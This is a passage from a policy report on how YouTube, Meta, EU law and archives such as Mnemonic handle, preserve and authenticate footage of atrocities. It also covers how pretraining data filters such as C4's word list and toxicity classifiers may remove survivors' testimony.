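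Scaled allowances could in theory handle such surges, but Meta granted only six in each of the last two years it has reported. A scaled allowance broad enough to cover all videos of military abuses in Sudan would in effect be a new exception to the rule. If Meta did not publish that exception, people filming the abuses would not know that they could post their videos. The Board recommended writing the exception into the rule, so that a video like the one from Sudan could stay up without an allowance.

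## Do standing exceptions for educational and documentary material work better?

A standing exception is a published clause that exempts a whole kind of material, such as documentary footage, whenever it meets stated conditions. In principle, it has two advantages over Meta's newsworthiness allowance. People who film abuses can read the conditions before they post, and ordinary reviewers can apply them without a specialist team. YouTube has such an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic (EDSA) material. Meta's policy on graphic content has a passage about raising awareness, though it is debatable whether this amounts to an exception.

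### How YouTube's exception works

According to a YouTube help page, the company first checks whether a video breaks a rule. If it does, YouTube looks at what context the video has, and then at where that context appears. It decides case by case, and adding context does not guarantee an exception.

The context can be basic facts about what the video shows, criticism or an opposing view, or a warning not to imitate what happens. Facts matter most for violent footage. Security footage of a robbery in which people are hurt is more likely to stay up if the uploader explains where and when it happened and why they are posting it, and less likely if they add a laughing emoji. Google's *Transparency Report* gives an example closer to the Syrian videos. A citizen journalist who films the beating of protesters could probably post the footage with a date and location, but YouTube might remove it as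 gratuitous without those details.

YouTube uploaders can put context in a video's images, audio, title or description. YouTube may ignore context in comments and tags, which viewers don't always see. For the material it considers most harmful, including graphic violence, it requires context in the images or audio, because people may watch the video embedded on another site.

YouTube's instructions for war footage are inconsistent. Its *Violent or graphic content policies* describe context in the title or description of an educational video as "insufficient", but later accept context in either place for footage of war zones, civil unrest and humanitarian crises. If a Syrian put the date and place in a video's description, the policies could therefore support either keeping the video up or taking it down.

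When YouTube keeps a graphic video, it may let only signed-in adults watch. Among other things, it considers whether gore is the focus of the video, how long the gore is shown and whether the uploader has blurred it.

### Footage that context may not save

YouTube may remove some material regardless of the context the uploader adds. Its list includes child sexual abuse material, violent sexual assault, decapitation, bomb-making instructions and people's private information. Two other entries matter especially for records of atrocities. One is footage that the perpetrator of a deadly or major violent event filmed, if it shows weapons, violence or injured victims. The other is unmodified reuploads of material that violent terrorist or criminal organisations made, or that glorifies them.

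There are good reasons to limit these exceptions. YouTube has removed all footage of violent sexual assault since October 2021, even when it is blurred or part of a documentary, because it could retraumatise victims and viewers. Some attackers film their attacks because they want an audience, and every copy of the footage may enlarge it.

But the limits also cover some of the best evidence. The al-Werfalli videos would probably fall under the first entry, since they show armed men shooting captives and his own side seems to have filmed them. Perpetrators often film from close enough to record faces and orders, but they have little reason to state the date and place for outsiders, and even less to condemn what is happening. A bystander filming under fire may also be unable to narrate.

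Someone else can add the context later, for example with a voice-over or on-screen text, but the altered copy is weaker as proof. An archive can publish the annotated version and keep the original, but an uploader whose only copy is on YouTube cannot. Narrating while filming can endanger witnesses, because their voices could identify them to the people they filmed.

YouTube has recently softened its wording. In April 2024 it said it did "not allow" perpetrators' footage even with documentary context, and it now says it "may not allow" such footage. The list of exclusions on the help page changed in the same way, although YouTube also added decapitation to it. The new wording seems to let reviewers keep a killer's video when, say, a human rights group has explained it. However, YouTube's *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy* still gives perpetrators' footage and raw reuploads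 as examples of what is not allowed, so an archivist could not predict from these pages whether YouTube would keep such a video.

### More room for political talk

YouTube has also widened its exceptions for videos in the public interest. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos*, a 2025 reprint from The New York Times, describes training material that YouTube gave its moderators in December 2024. Until then, YouTube had removed a public-interest video if a quarter of its content broke the rules, but from 18 December it allowed up to half. It also told moderators to consult their superiors when in doubt instead of removing the video.

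YouTube did not announce the change. A spokeswoman told the Times that the company updates its guidance as the meaning of "public interest" evolves, and that its goal is still to protect free expression while limiting "egregious harm".

The higher limit probably does little for atrocity footage. If moderators measure by running time, a ten-minute news report with four minutes of prohibited images would now pass, when it would have failed under the old limit. A 40-second clip of a shooting, with nothing before or after it, would still fail. It is also unclear whether moderators apply the limit to graphic footage at all, because the examples in the training material were about speech: a false claim about vaccines, a slur in a 43-minute discussion of cabinet appointments, and a commentator in South Korea who imagined the country's former president in a guillotine.

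A second change, in December 2025, was also mainly about politics. Naidu (2025) reports in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* that YouTube added public-interest content to the exceptions in several policies, including those on hate speech, child safety and misinformation. Its examples were parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches and debates over government actions. YouTube's pages on graphic violence and extremist organisations now contain the same examples. People speaking in parliaments and at rallies are easier to recognise as public figures than someone filming from a window in Idlib. YouTube's help page already listed war footage as a possible public-interest exception in April 2024, so such footage did not need the new wording.

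YouTube's log of policy updates lists neither change. People who upload evidence could not have known about the first until the Times reported it, and they could have noticed the second only by comparing versions of the rules.

### Meta's warning screens and awareness clause

Meta relies more on a middle course between removing graphic material and leaving it open to everyone. It covers some posts with a warning that users must click through, and hides some from anyone under 18. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* sorts images of real people roughly as follows:

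| What the post shows | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Video of dismemberment, exposed organs, charred bodies or throat-slitting, outside a medical setting | Removal |
| The same things in a medical setting, or in a still image | Warning screen, adults only |
| A violent death or its aftermath, or brutality towards a restrained person | Warning screen, adults only |
| An uncovered dead body with no sign of violence | Adults only |
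| Images that would get a warning screen, with a remark enjoying the suffering | Removal |

As written, Meta's policy is more permissive than YouTube's toward some evidence. A video of a commander shooting bound captives would get a warning screen, whoever filmed it, as long as nothing in it falls under the first row. Meta removes the video if the killer posts it with a gloating caption, but a human rights group can post the same footage with a neutral caption. Meta could still remove both copies under another rule, such as the one on prisoners of war.

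A warning screen lets adults see the footage and gives other users a choice. In a 2023 review of research, Meta found that graphic content can cause short-term distress and that warnings and context may reduce it. But Meta has sometimes also limited a video's reach. When it restored a video of the aftermath of an air strike near al-Shifa hospital in Gaza in 2023, it stopped recommending the video to users, according to Silicon UK's *Oversight Board Reverses Meta Removal Of Graphic Israel-Gaza Videos*. The Oversight Board objected because a video that few people see does little to raise awareness.

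In the introduction to its policy, Meta recognises that people may share graphic content to shed light on or condemn human rights abuses or armed conflict, and writes that its policies "allow room for discussion and awareness raising accordingly". But the list of prohibited videos contains no exception for awareness-raising, a gap the Oversight Board found in the Sudan case.

Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content in Human Rights Abuse Contexts* (2023), a set of slides for an internal policy meeting, compares two options. The first was to keep removing the most graphic videos by default and allow some after individual review, or with scaled allowances in a crisis. The second was a true standing exception. Videos of dismemberment, exposed organs and charred bodies would stay up behind a warning whenever people shared them to raise awareness, and only videos of decapitation and throat-slitting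 would still need an allowance.

The public seemed to favour something like the second option. In a survey of 23,400 adults in 13 countries, 79% supported keeping the most disturbing images of human rights abuses on Facebook, 59% with a warning label and 20% without one. But the 119 outside experts and groups that Meta consulted could not agree on what counts as a "human rights abuse context". Some also raised concerns about the safety of the people shown and the risk that bad actors would exploit the exception.

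Meta's examples show why a definition was hard to write. One of the three videos had no caption, and another had only a sentence asking why people do such things, so a reviewer could not have told from the text alone whether either user meant to document an abuse. Meta kept the first option, as its policy team recommended. The clause therefore depends on escalation for the most graphic videos, as the newsworthiness allowance does.

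### Two videos from Iran

In January 2026 Iranian security forces used lethal force against nationwide protests, and the authorities cut off the internet. The following month two Instagram users posted videos of the dead and badly injured. One wrote that the footage was from a Tehran hospital on 8 January and described it as a violation of human dignity. The other wrote that the footage was from morgues in Mashhad and showed the scale of what had happened on 9 January. Both captions included a warning about the images.

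Meta removed both posts. The users appealed to the Oversight Board, and after the Board raised the cases, Meta decided it had been wrong. It restored the videos behind warning screens, for adults only. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026), published on 1 September, formally overturned the original removals.

Meta gave two reasons for its reversal. Both captions contained awareness-raising language, and both videos showed bodies wrapped in bags in a medical setting. The second reason would have been enough by itself, because Meta's ordinary rule for medical settings calls for a warning screen, not removal. Meta's first decision missed both grounds for keeping the posts, so the case is stronger evidence about enforcement than about the awareness clause.

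The delay probably did more harm in the second user's case, because that user wanted to help people find the bodies of missing relatives. The first user, a journalist, called the footage evidence of state atrocities, and it can still serve as evidence if restored late.

Other cases followed the same course. The Oversight Board's *Footage of Massacres in Syria* describes one from December 2024, when a Facebook user posted a video of beatings, stabbings and people on fire in Syria, with an Arabic caption condemning the perpetrators. Meta removed the video and restored it only after the Board intervened.

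In the al-Shifa case, Meta's automated systems removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal because a classifier was highly confident that the video broke the rules, according to the Board's ruling as reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Meta later admitted that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs. The Board added that, even if it did, the video should have stayed up behind a warning because the user was condemning the violence. The classifier's confidence had no bearing on whether the user was condemning the violence unless the classifier had taken the caption into account.

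YouTube gives more assurance about human review, but only for videos flagged by users. It states that trained reviewers check these videos before it acts on them, partly to protect educational and documentary content. In early 2020, however, software had flagged nearly all the videos YouTube removed. The help page on EDSA used to state that "our content reviewers" assess each exception, but YouTube has since replaced those words with "we". The change may only be stylistic, but YouTube no longer promises on that page that a person will assess each exception.

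### When another rule applies

*The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026), a study of complaints about Meta, gives some idea of which rules cause the most trouble for people who document violence, something individual cases cannot show. 7amleh and a researcher at Utrecht University worked together on the study, which analysed 3,520 cases that users submitted to 7amleh between January 2021 and December 2025. The cases divide almost equally between Facebook and Instagram, and include suspended accounts and limits on livestreaming as well as removed posts.

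The researchers could identify the rule involved in only 1,144 cases. Meta had named the rule in some of these, and the researchers inferred it in many others from what the user had submitted. The policy on graphic content accounted for 61 cases, or 5.3%, though its share rose from 3.4% before 7 October 2023 to 8.3% afterwards. The policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, which bans praise and support for groups that Meta has designated as violent, accounted for 654 cases, or 57.2%. Among journalists, it accounted for 128 of 180 cases.

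That policy has its own standing exception for people who report on, neutrally discuss or condemn such groups, and Meta explained what it meant by news reporting in August 2023. The study describes media outlets that nevertheless lost posts or accounts over neutral reports and quotations from public statements. Meta later restored 28 of the 102 media cases under the policy. Even a perfect exception for graphic footage would not have helped a journalist whose account Meta suspended for naming an armed group.

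These figures come from users who chose to submit their cases because they believed Meta had treated them wrongly, so they cannot show how often Meta makes mistakes or whether it treats Palestinians worse than others. The researchers could see both the post and Meta's response in only 620 cases, and they usually knew little about an account's earlier violations. Their summary gives 926 restored cases in one place and 347 in another, perhaps because the counts cover different subsets. The researchers call the erasure of Palestinian content "intentional", but complaints like these cannot establish what Meta intended.

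Meta does not seem to have responded publicly to the study. Kishtwari's *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* (2026) reports that the news site Novara Media asked the company for comment, but includes no reply. The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) repeats only Meta's earlier statements that it was improving its moderation of Arabic and sending posts to reviewers who know the dialect. Meta also did not respond to almost half of the 2,828 appeals that 7amleh submitted for users over the five years.

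### Does the wording or the enforcement matter more?

When a rule prohibits material outright, even a moderator who reads it carefully has to remove the material, so changing the rule's wording can help. Meta's list for removal covers a video of a charred body in a street, and YouTube's exception may not cover a perpetrator's video. Meta also used to treat the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever people used it about someone on its list of dangerous individuals. Cristiano found that complaints involving the word fell significantly after Meta dropped that blanket rule in July 2024, but this is weak evidence because the study contains only 17 such cases.

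In the cases that outsiders know most about, enforcement mattered more than exceptions. One post in the decisions the Board published in April 2026 came from a Ukrainian news organisation and included an image of a captured soldier's slit throat. The post needed no documentary exception. Meta explained that its ordinary rule puts still images of this kind behind a warning screen, and that it had removed the post by mistake.

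But these cases probably exaggerate the role of enforcement. The Board issues such summary decisions only when Meta has admitted an error. If a moderator correctly applies a rule that is too strict, Meta has no error to admit, and the case is less likely to become public. Meta's published data do not settle the matter either. The Board has asked for error rates for each rule by country and language, but as of the last reported update, Meta was still preparing an overview of its accuracy and planned to share it with the Board confidentially.

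A standing exception therefore works better than a case-by-case allowance mainly when ordinary reviewers, or the software that replaces them, can apply it at the first decision. Meta's awareness clause mostly doesn't meet this condition for the most graphic videos, because the instruction to remove them comes first. YouTube's exception comes closer because checking for context is part of the procedure, but it favours people who can edit and explain their footage over those who could only record it.

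## Can violent material be preserved without being shown?

A platform or an archive can remove violent material from public view, keep a copy, and let only certain people, such as investigators, open it. Newsworthiness allowances and documentary exceptions determine whether the public may see a video, which is a separate question from whether it should be kept.

Preserving footage without showing it suits the material that context-based exceptions handle worst. A killer's own video, with no date, no narration and a gloating caption, may fail every test of context that YouTube applies, but a prosecutor can still use a locked copy, and nobody has to decide whether the uploader meant well. Preservation does little for news value, though, since a locked copy of the video from Sudan could not have warned anyone nearby.

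### Archives outside the platforms

The best-tested stores belong to Mnemonic, the non-profit that runs the Syrian Archive. Kayyali (2022), in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, dates the Syrian Archive to 2014, when it had become clear that social media posts were both a memory of the conflict and potential evidence. Mnemonic began in 2017 as an umbrella organisation for several such archives, according to Rights CoLab, a human rights organisation. Mnemonic has since added archives for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine.

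The Syrian Archive describes first building a database of credible sources, including public accounts and people who send in material directly. It also describes a standard set of details to record about each item. Exposing the Invisible's *Open Source Research Methods* lists the later steps in order as capture, preservation, verification and analysis. Researchers copy material before checking it because a post may disappear while they are still working out where a video was filmed. The archive therefore stores some videos that turn out to be mislabelled or false.

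Verifying and labelling videos takes people much longer than copying them. Hadi Al Khatib, who founded the Syrian Archive, told Global Voices that the data is "useless if it's not labeled or searchable". With labels, researchers can group videos by incident. At the time of that interview, the archive had documented 212 chemical attacks in Syria, while the French foreign ministry and a United Nations commission had confirmed 163. The difference could mean that the archive found attacks the others missed or that it accepted weaker proof.

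Staff have to watch this material even if the public doesn't. Exposing the Invisible's *Investigating Visual Media Conflict and Power* describes simple protections. Researchers turn off the sound when they don't need it and concentrate on a street sign or a timestamp instead of the injuries.

Mnemonic had helped to restore more than 650,000 items by 2020. Goethe-Institut's *Syrian Archive and the Mnemonic Help Desk* credits the Syrian Archive and two partner organisations with prompting investigations of Syrian officials.

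An outside archive can save only what it finds before it is taken down. It cannot save a video that software removes before any user has seen it, and it cannot copy information the public never sees, such as the uploader's account details.

### Proving that a file has not changed

Ulbricht, Moxley and colleagues (2022) point out in *Digital Eyewitnesses* that lawyers must guard a stored video against tampering and eventually authenticate it in court. Archives rely on a cryptographic hash and a custody log for this.

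Platforms use hashes to find copies of banned videos, while an archive uses them to show that its copy hasn't changed. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files with matching hashes are almost certainly identical.

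A custody log records everyone who has handled the file and what they did with it. For the killer's video from the imaginary massacre, it might look like this, with invented hashes:

| Date | Handler | Action | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2024 | Archivist | Downloads the video and notes its address, caption and uploader | 9c41… |
| 3 March 2024 | Archivist | Copies it to a second server | 9c41… |
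| 20 June 2024 | Researcher | Makes a working copy and blurs the victims' faces | e07a… (working copy) |
| 5 May 2026 | Prosecutor | Receives the original and computes its hash again | 9c41… |

The prosecutor's hash matches the first entry in the log, so the file is the one the archivist downloaded two years earlier. If anyone had cut a single second from it, the hashes would differ. The blurred copy has its own hash, and the log records the reason.

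The hash can't verify anything that happened before the download. It can't distinguish a staged video from a genuine one, and platforms usually compress uploads, so the archivist's file may already differ from the one on the killer's phone. Someone who controlled both the archive and its log could also replace the video and rewrite the entries. An archive can make that much harder by giving each hash to an outside party on the day of collection.

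The Berkeley Protocol, a guide to online investigations from the United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, sets a common standard for such precautions. It recommends that investigators save the web address, the page's source code, a full-page image, the media file and its metadata, along with a hash and a note of who collected the item and when. They should also record the context around a post and work on a copy, leaving the preserved original untouched. The protocol also calls for data minimisation, collecting only what an investigation needs. That is hard to reconcile with copying an entire channel before YouTube deletes it, although an archivist can reasonably answer that nobody yet knows which videos a future trial will need.

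Courts are free to ignore the protocol, and little is still known about how judges treat files preserved this way. Starling Lab's *New Evidence Techniques Document Bombed Ukrainian Schools For ICC* describes a project to show that material about attacks on schools could meet the International Criminal Court's standards. Sending such a file to prosecutors is a useful test of the method, but it does not show whether a judge would accept the evidence after a challenge from the defence.

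### One hour to remove, six months to keep

European Union law already requires companies to preserve some of what they remove. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), an authority in any member state can order a hosting service, such as a social media platform, to take down terrorist content or block it throughout the EU. The service must comply within one hour of receiving the order. The authority must give the material's exact address and explain why it counts as terrorist content. Material counts if it incites, solicits or threatens terrorist offences or gives instructions for them, and incitement can include glorifying an attack.

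The regulation exempts material shared for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. Whoever applies it must assess the "true purpose" of sharing the material. A human rights group could therefore post an execution video that the killers would not be allowed to post. During the negotiations, the digital rights group CDT (2020) published a letter asking lawmakers to define research materials to include content serving as evidence. The final text contains no such definition, so a witness who posts raw footage without explanation depends on the authority to recognise the purpose.

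The service must keep what it removes for six months, together with related data that would otherwise disappear, such as the uploader's identity and IP address. Outside archives usually cannot get this data. The service may use the preserved copy only to handle complaints and legal challenges, so that it can restore material removed in error, and to prevent, investigate or prosecute terrorist offences.

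If an authority orders the removal of the killer's video, a counter-terrorism prosecutor can seek the preserved copy, but the regulation gives no access to historians, journalists or human rights archives. It doesn't mention war crimes either, although a prosecutor may be able to treat the same killing as both a war crime and a terrorist offence. An authority or court can extend the six-month preservation period only if a challenge to the removal is still under way. Police who want the video for a longer investigation must secure their own copy before that period ends. International investigators often arrive years later, when the service no longer has to keep the video.

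The duty is also limited to removals made under an order, or under the special measures a service must adopt once an authority has declared it "exposed" to terrorist content, for example after two final orders in a year. It does not cover ordinary moderation under the company's own rules, or removals after a referral, in which police point out a post and leave the company to decide whether it breaks those rules.

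Authorities use referrals far more often than removal orders. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) summarises the European Commission's evaluation of the regulation, adopted on 30 November. Between July 2023 and October 2026, member states issued just over 3,400 orders and almost 190,000 referrals, about 56 for every order. Companies also told FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, that their own moderation removes much more terrorist content than authorities flag. The regulation therefore probably does not require companies to preserve anything after most removals.

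By April 2025, removal orders had led companies to take down the content in 92% of cases, and the Commission considers the rules effective against terrorism and extremism online, according to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026). But the removal rate would be just as high if some of the orders were mistaken, because companies have almost no time to object. One company told FRA that it always removes material first and reviews it afterwards. Some larger companies try to assess the material within the hour, but they mostly remove it before they get answers to their questions.

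There is much less evidence about the exemption. FRA interviewed 62 experts for its study, published in January 2026, and found that few had needed to decide whether the exemption applied. One official described a video that would have counted as terrorist content if a university had not shared it for teaching. Another said of educational platforms, "we don't touch them, if we know them". This should reassure a university more than an unknown person filming in Idlib. Officials also have reason to be suspicious, because some propagandists pose as journalists or teachers.

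No court seems to have tested the exemption in the regulation's early years. FRA found no legal challenge to any order by the end of 2024. Authorities may have chosen their targets well, and one expert thought that limited staff kept them to obvious propaganda. Uploaders may also have decided that a challenge wasn't worth the trouble, since they may have to go to court in another country over a video that will have lost its news value by the time a judge rules. Some may never learn why their video disappeared.

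The preservation duty is even harder to judge. FRA's study covers the definition of terrorist content, removal orders, moderation and remedies, but has no chapter on preservation. We can't tell from counts of orders and removals how often police asked for a preserved copy, or whether one ever helped convict anyone. The European Commission (2026) said in February that it would consider revising the regulation after the evaluation. A revision would be a chance to collect such figures and to add war crimes cases to the permitted purposes.

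### What the platforms keep

Platforms may keep removed material for a long time even without such a law. Human Rights Watch knew of a case in which YouTube restored content two years after removing it, so YouTube must have kept a copy. In August 2020, Facebook told the organisation that the law limited how long it could keep removed content, and that the period depended on the type of abuse. Facebook said it would preserve material for 90 days after a valid request while it waited for formal legal papers, but Human Rights Watch knew of content that had stayed on its servers much longer. Twitter would say only that retention periods varied by type of information.

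Outside groups had difficulty getting access to removed material. In May 2020 Human Rights Watch sent Facebook, Twitter and Google links to the 619 items missing from its reports and asked to regain access to them for archival purposes. Google had not replied by the time the organisation published its findings, and Facebook answered only briefly. When companies had received similar requests, they had sometimes put a post back online, but otherwise they said that sharing it would be illegal. Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a company had privately given journalists or independent groups a removed post.

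National police can usually compel disclosure with a warrant or court order. International investigators lack those powers, so Human Rights Watch proposed an independent repository to store publicly posted material that might be evidence of serious crimes and share it with the right people.

The American system for images of child sexual abuse has served as a model for preserving material without showing it. Companies registered in the United States had to remove such images, preserve them for 90 days, and send a copy, along with the metadata and user data, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The centre, a private non-profit, has a legal right to hold the material indefinitely, and it alerts police in the United States and abroad. This shows that a non-governmental body can run a large store of material that nobody else may lawfully possess.

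The comparison has limits. Moderators can usually recognise child abuse from the image alone, but a video of a soldier firing a rifle may show a murder or an ordinary battle. Companies would have to either send far more material than investigators could use or guess what might matter later. The repository would also need its own law, because the centre's right to hold images comes from legislation written for that purpose.

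In the Armenian case in 2023, the Oversight Board asked Meta to create an evidence protocol and publish it. The Board thought Meta was uniquely placed to help, whether it removed a post or left it up. Later that year, Meta told the Board it was developing a consistent approach to retaining potential evidence of atrocity crimes. The Board had good reason to ask for publication, because an investigator who doesn't know how long Meta keeps a video can't tell when a request will be too late.

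### Objections to a permanent store

Victims have the strongest claim against keeping such footage. The captives in the Armenian video did not choose to appear in it, and their families might prefer that no copy survived. Preservation is still better for them than an exception that leaves the video public, because a platform can take their faces out of public view without destroying proof of how their captors treated them. Privacy is a better argument for limiting access and storage time than for deletion. Six months seems too short for crimes that courts investigate years later, but keeping everything forever is hard to justify when most of it will never reach a court. A repository could review its holdings periodically and delete what no investigator is likely to need.

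The store could also leak. A stolen collection of public posts would reveal little that had not already been online, but a collection that linked each video to an IP address could lead a government to the people who filmed it. The EU regulation requires a high level of security for preserved data but lets each company choose its methods. A safer design would keep the footage in the repository and the account data with the platform, and combine them only for a particular case. Investigators would still depend on the platform's cooperation for part of their evidence.

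Opinions differ most on who should decide about access. Letting any police force request material would also let a government request videos of its own soldiers, but accepting requests only from international courts would exclude historians and the national prosecutors who bring many war crimes cases. Human Rights Watch wanted an independent organisation to hold the material, with careful limits on public access, but left the details to a consultation between companies, investigators and civil society. It also cited research at Berkeley that compared five possible kinds of archive.

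American law is the most immediate obstacle, since the largest platforms are American. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids online services from handing over the contents of users' communications without a warrant or the user's consent. Lawyers can argue that posting a video publicly counts as consent to others seeing it, but a company gains little by testing that argument and risks being sued. Consent could still help in simpler cases, such as returning a removed video to its uploader or sending it to an archive the uploader names. It would not help when the uploader is dead, like Al-Mutez Billah, or is the killer.

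Congress could remove the obstacle with an exception for atrocity evidence, as it did for child abuse images. Until it does, investigators without police powers depend mainly on outside archives like Mnemonic's, which have been saving public posts and helping to get them restored for more than a decade. The EU has shown that it can make companies remove material within hours and keep some of it for six months, but it has not yet shown that these copies help anyone investigate an atrocity.

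## How do pretraining filters treat writing about atrocities?

Whether a survivor's written testimony stays in a training dataset depends on which filters the developer uses and how strict they are. If the filters remove it, the survivor will almost certainly never find out. By contrast, a survivor whose video is removed from YouTube can see that it is gone and appeal.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that most developers still rely on simple rules that target particular web addresses and explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

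### One listed word

The best-studied word list is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, from the picture library Shutterstock. The company says it used the list to keep bad words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Staff chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and Shutterstock admits that the answers are subjective. The researchers who built C4 from an April 2019 copy of Common Crawl applied the list to web pages and removed every page that contained even one listed word.

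C4's blocklist consists mainly of sexual vocabulary, with some racial and homophobic slurs. Suppose a survivor of a massacre writes 5,000 words about it and mentions once that the militiamen demanded sex from their prisoners. C4's rule removes the page because it contains the word "sex". If the survivor leaves that sentence out and quotes no slurs, the page probably stays, however graphically it describes the killings. A leaflet praising the massacre also stays, as long as its author avoided obscenities.

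Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but cut the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed pages were therefore, on average, more than three times as long as those that stayed. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, and testimonies, judgments and memoirs tend to be long.

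The team then grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Nobody counted the accounts of atrocities among the removed pages, but a court judgment about rape would fit this pattern of removal well.

The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These figures are rough because software estimated the dialects from each page's wording. Still, an oral history in the speaker's own dialect was probably much more likely to be removed than a historian's summary of it. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build training data.

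Some of C4's other rules could damage testimony whatever its subject. One deleted every line with fewer than three words. If a court transcript prints each answer on its own line, this rule would keep a question about whether the witness saw the shooting but delete the answer "Yes".

Lists of hateful terms produce different errors. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested a refined version of the Hatebase list, which focuses on racist and misogynist language. The five entries that matched most often in Common Crawl included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A filter based on this list would flag a sentence containing one of these terms, whether it came from a former slave's memoir or a wedding announcement.

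### Lists of addresses

*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes UT1, a list of web addresses that schools commonly use to control internet access. The list is sorted by theme, such as adult sites, gambling and blogs. People and software both add entries, and the maintainer updates it two or three times a week. The adult category has about 3.7 million entries.

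That list also covers some social networks and other sites where users may post adult material. A developer who blocks such a site entirely also removes any survivor's testimony posted there, but would keep the same testimony on a museum's website, including any slurs it quotes.

An address list is probably the safest of these filters for material that established institutions publish. It is riskier for witnesses who publish their own material on blogs and social networks, as many Syrians did with their videos. It also misses propaganda on sites that nobody has listed yet.

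### Scores and thresholds

A classifier's score depends heavily on its training examples. The toxicity filter for Dolma, an open training collection, learned from the Jigsaw dataset of online comments that people had labelled for abuse. It uses FastText, a simple method that counts words and short phrases and mostly ignores how they fit together. It therefore treats "The soldiers shouted 'kill them all'" much like "Kill them all". HateBERT, a more elaborate model, uses more context, but its developers trained it on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse, where people were mostly not quoting anyone.

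Developers and researchers choose very different toxicity thresholds. Stranisci and Hardmeier removed sentences that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, rated at 0.8 or above. *Towards Safer Pretraining* found that 0.4 worked best for whole web pages. A 0.8 threshold would keep a passage that quotes a killer's threat and scores 0.6, while a 0.4 threshold would remove it.

Length also affects whether a classifier removes a page. *Towards Safer Pretraining* scored whole pages with Perspective by cutting each page into 500-character pieces and using the highest score. If each harmless piece had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, a testimony of 10,000 characters, or 20 pieces, would have an 18% chance of removal. A leaflet of 1,000 characters would have only a 2% chance. In practice, one quoted threat may be enough to remove the whole testimony. A developer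 could remove only the flagged sentences instead, but then the testimony would lose the killers' own words, which may be the best evidence of what they intended.

Classifiers also differ in what they flag as toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of about 103,000 English pages each, looking at text that mentioned named people. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, while Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity Check flagged 2,155, but matched only 35.8% of the Dolma classifier's choices. The developer's choice of filter may therefore determine whether a page of testimony is kept.

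Quality filters, which keep text that resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia, removed far more than any of these. In the same test, they removed between 11% and 45% of the mentions of named people, while the toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. They were also bad at removing toxic text, and the version based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged. Quality filters may therefore be more likely than toxicity filters to remove a survivor's account in rough translation.

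### Pages that only report violence

*Towards Safer Pretraining*, by a team at Microsoft, is the most direct attempt to separate accounts of harm from harmful material. It labels each page safe, topical or toxic on five subjects: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Under hate and violence, neutral documentation of extremist activity counts as topical and endorsement of terrorism as toxic. The paper's example of a topical page is an encyclopedia's history of riots and protests in the United States.

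The researchers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and had it label three million pages, one million from each of three collections:

| Collection | Toxic, all subjects | Topical, all subjects | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

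Pages that discuss hate and violence outnumber pages that promote them by about six to one in Common Crawl and twelve to one in FineWeb. General cleaning seems to raise the share of pages that discuss these subjects because it removes shopping sites and keeps more news. C4's word list seems to have worked mainly as designed. Toxic sexual content was 2.2% of Common Crawl but only 0.5% of C4, whereas toxic hate and violence was no rarer in C4 than in the raw crawl.

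To filter at a larger scale, the team trained a much smaller model, HarmFormer, on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o. It handles up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so it may classify a long testimony by its opening alone. Its precision was 92% and its recall 88% on toxic sexual content, but on toxic hate and violence they were only 59% and 44%, so about four in ten of the pages it flagged there were wrongly flagged, and it missed more than half of the pages it should have caught.

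Most of HarmFormer's false positives were "reporting pages," which describe an incident or repeat someone's hateful statement without justifying it. Human rights reports do this, and so does much testimony.

Even these weak scores are hard to interpret, because the test compared HarmFormer with GPT-4o's labels rather than human ones. The team checked GPT-4o separately on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. For hate and violence, its precision was 73% and its recall 61%, and the researchers again attributed the errors to reporting pages. Only 43 of the 491 pages were toxic in that category, so GPT-4o caught about 26 and missed about 17. HarmFormer therefore learned from labels in which reports were already confused with propaganda. On a set of short texts with human labels, HarmFormer's precision was 64% and its recall 84% across all kinds of harm, but the team published no comparison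 with human labels for full web pages. GPT-4o's errors also affect the percentages in the table.

All the pages were in English. Newer models may well follow such instructions better than GPT-4o did, but the instructions don't automatically work with every model. With Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, recall across all toxic pages fell from 79% to 23%.

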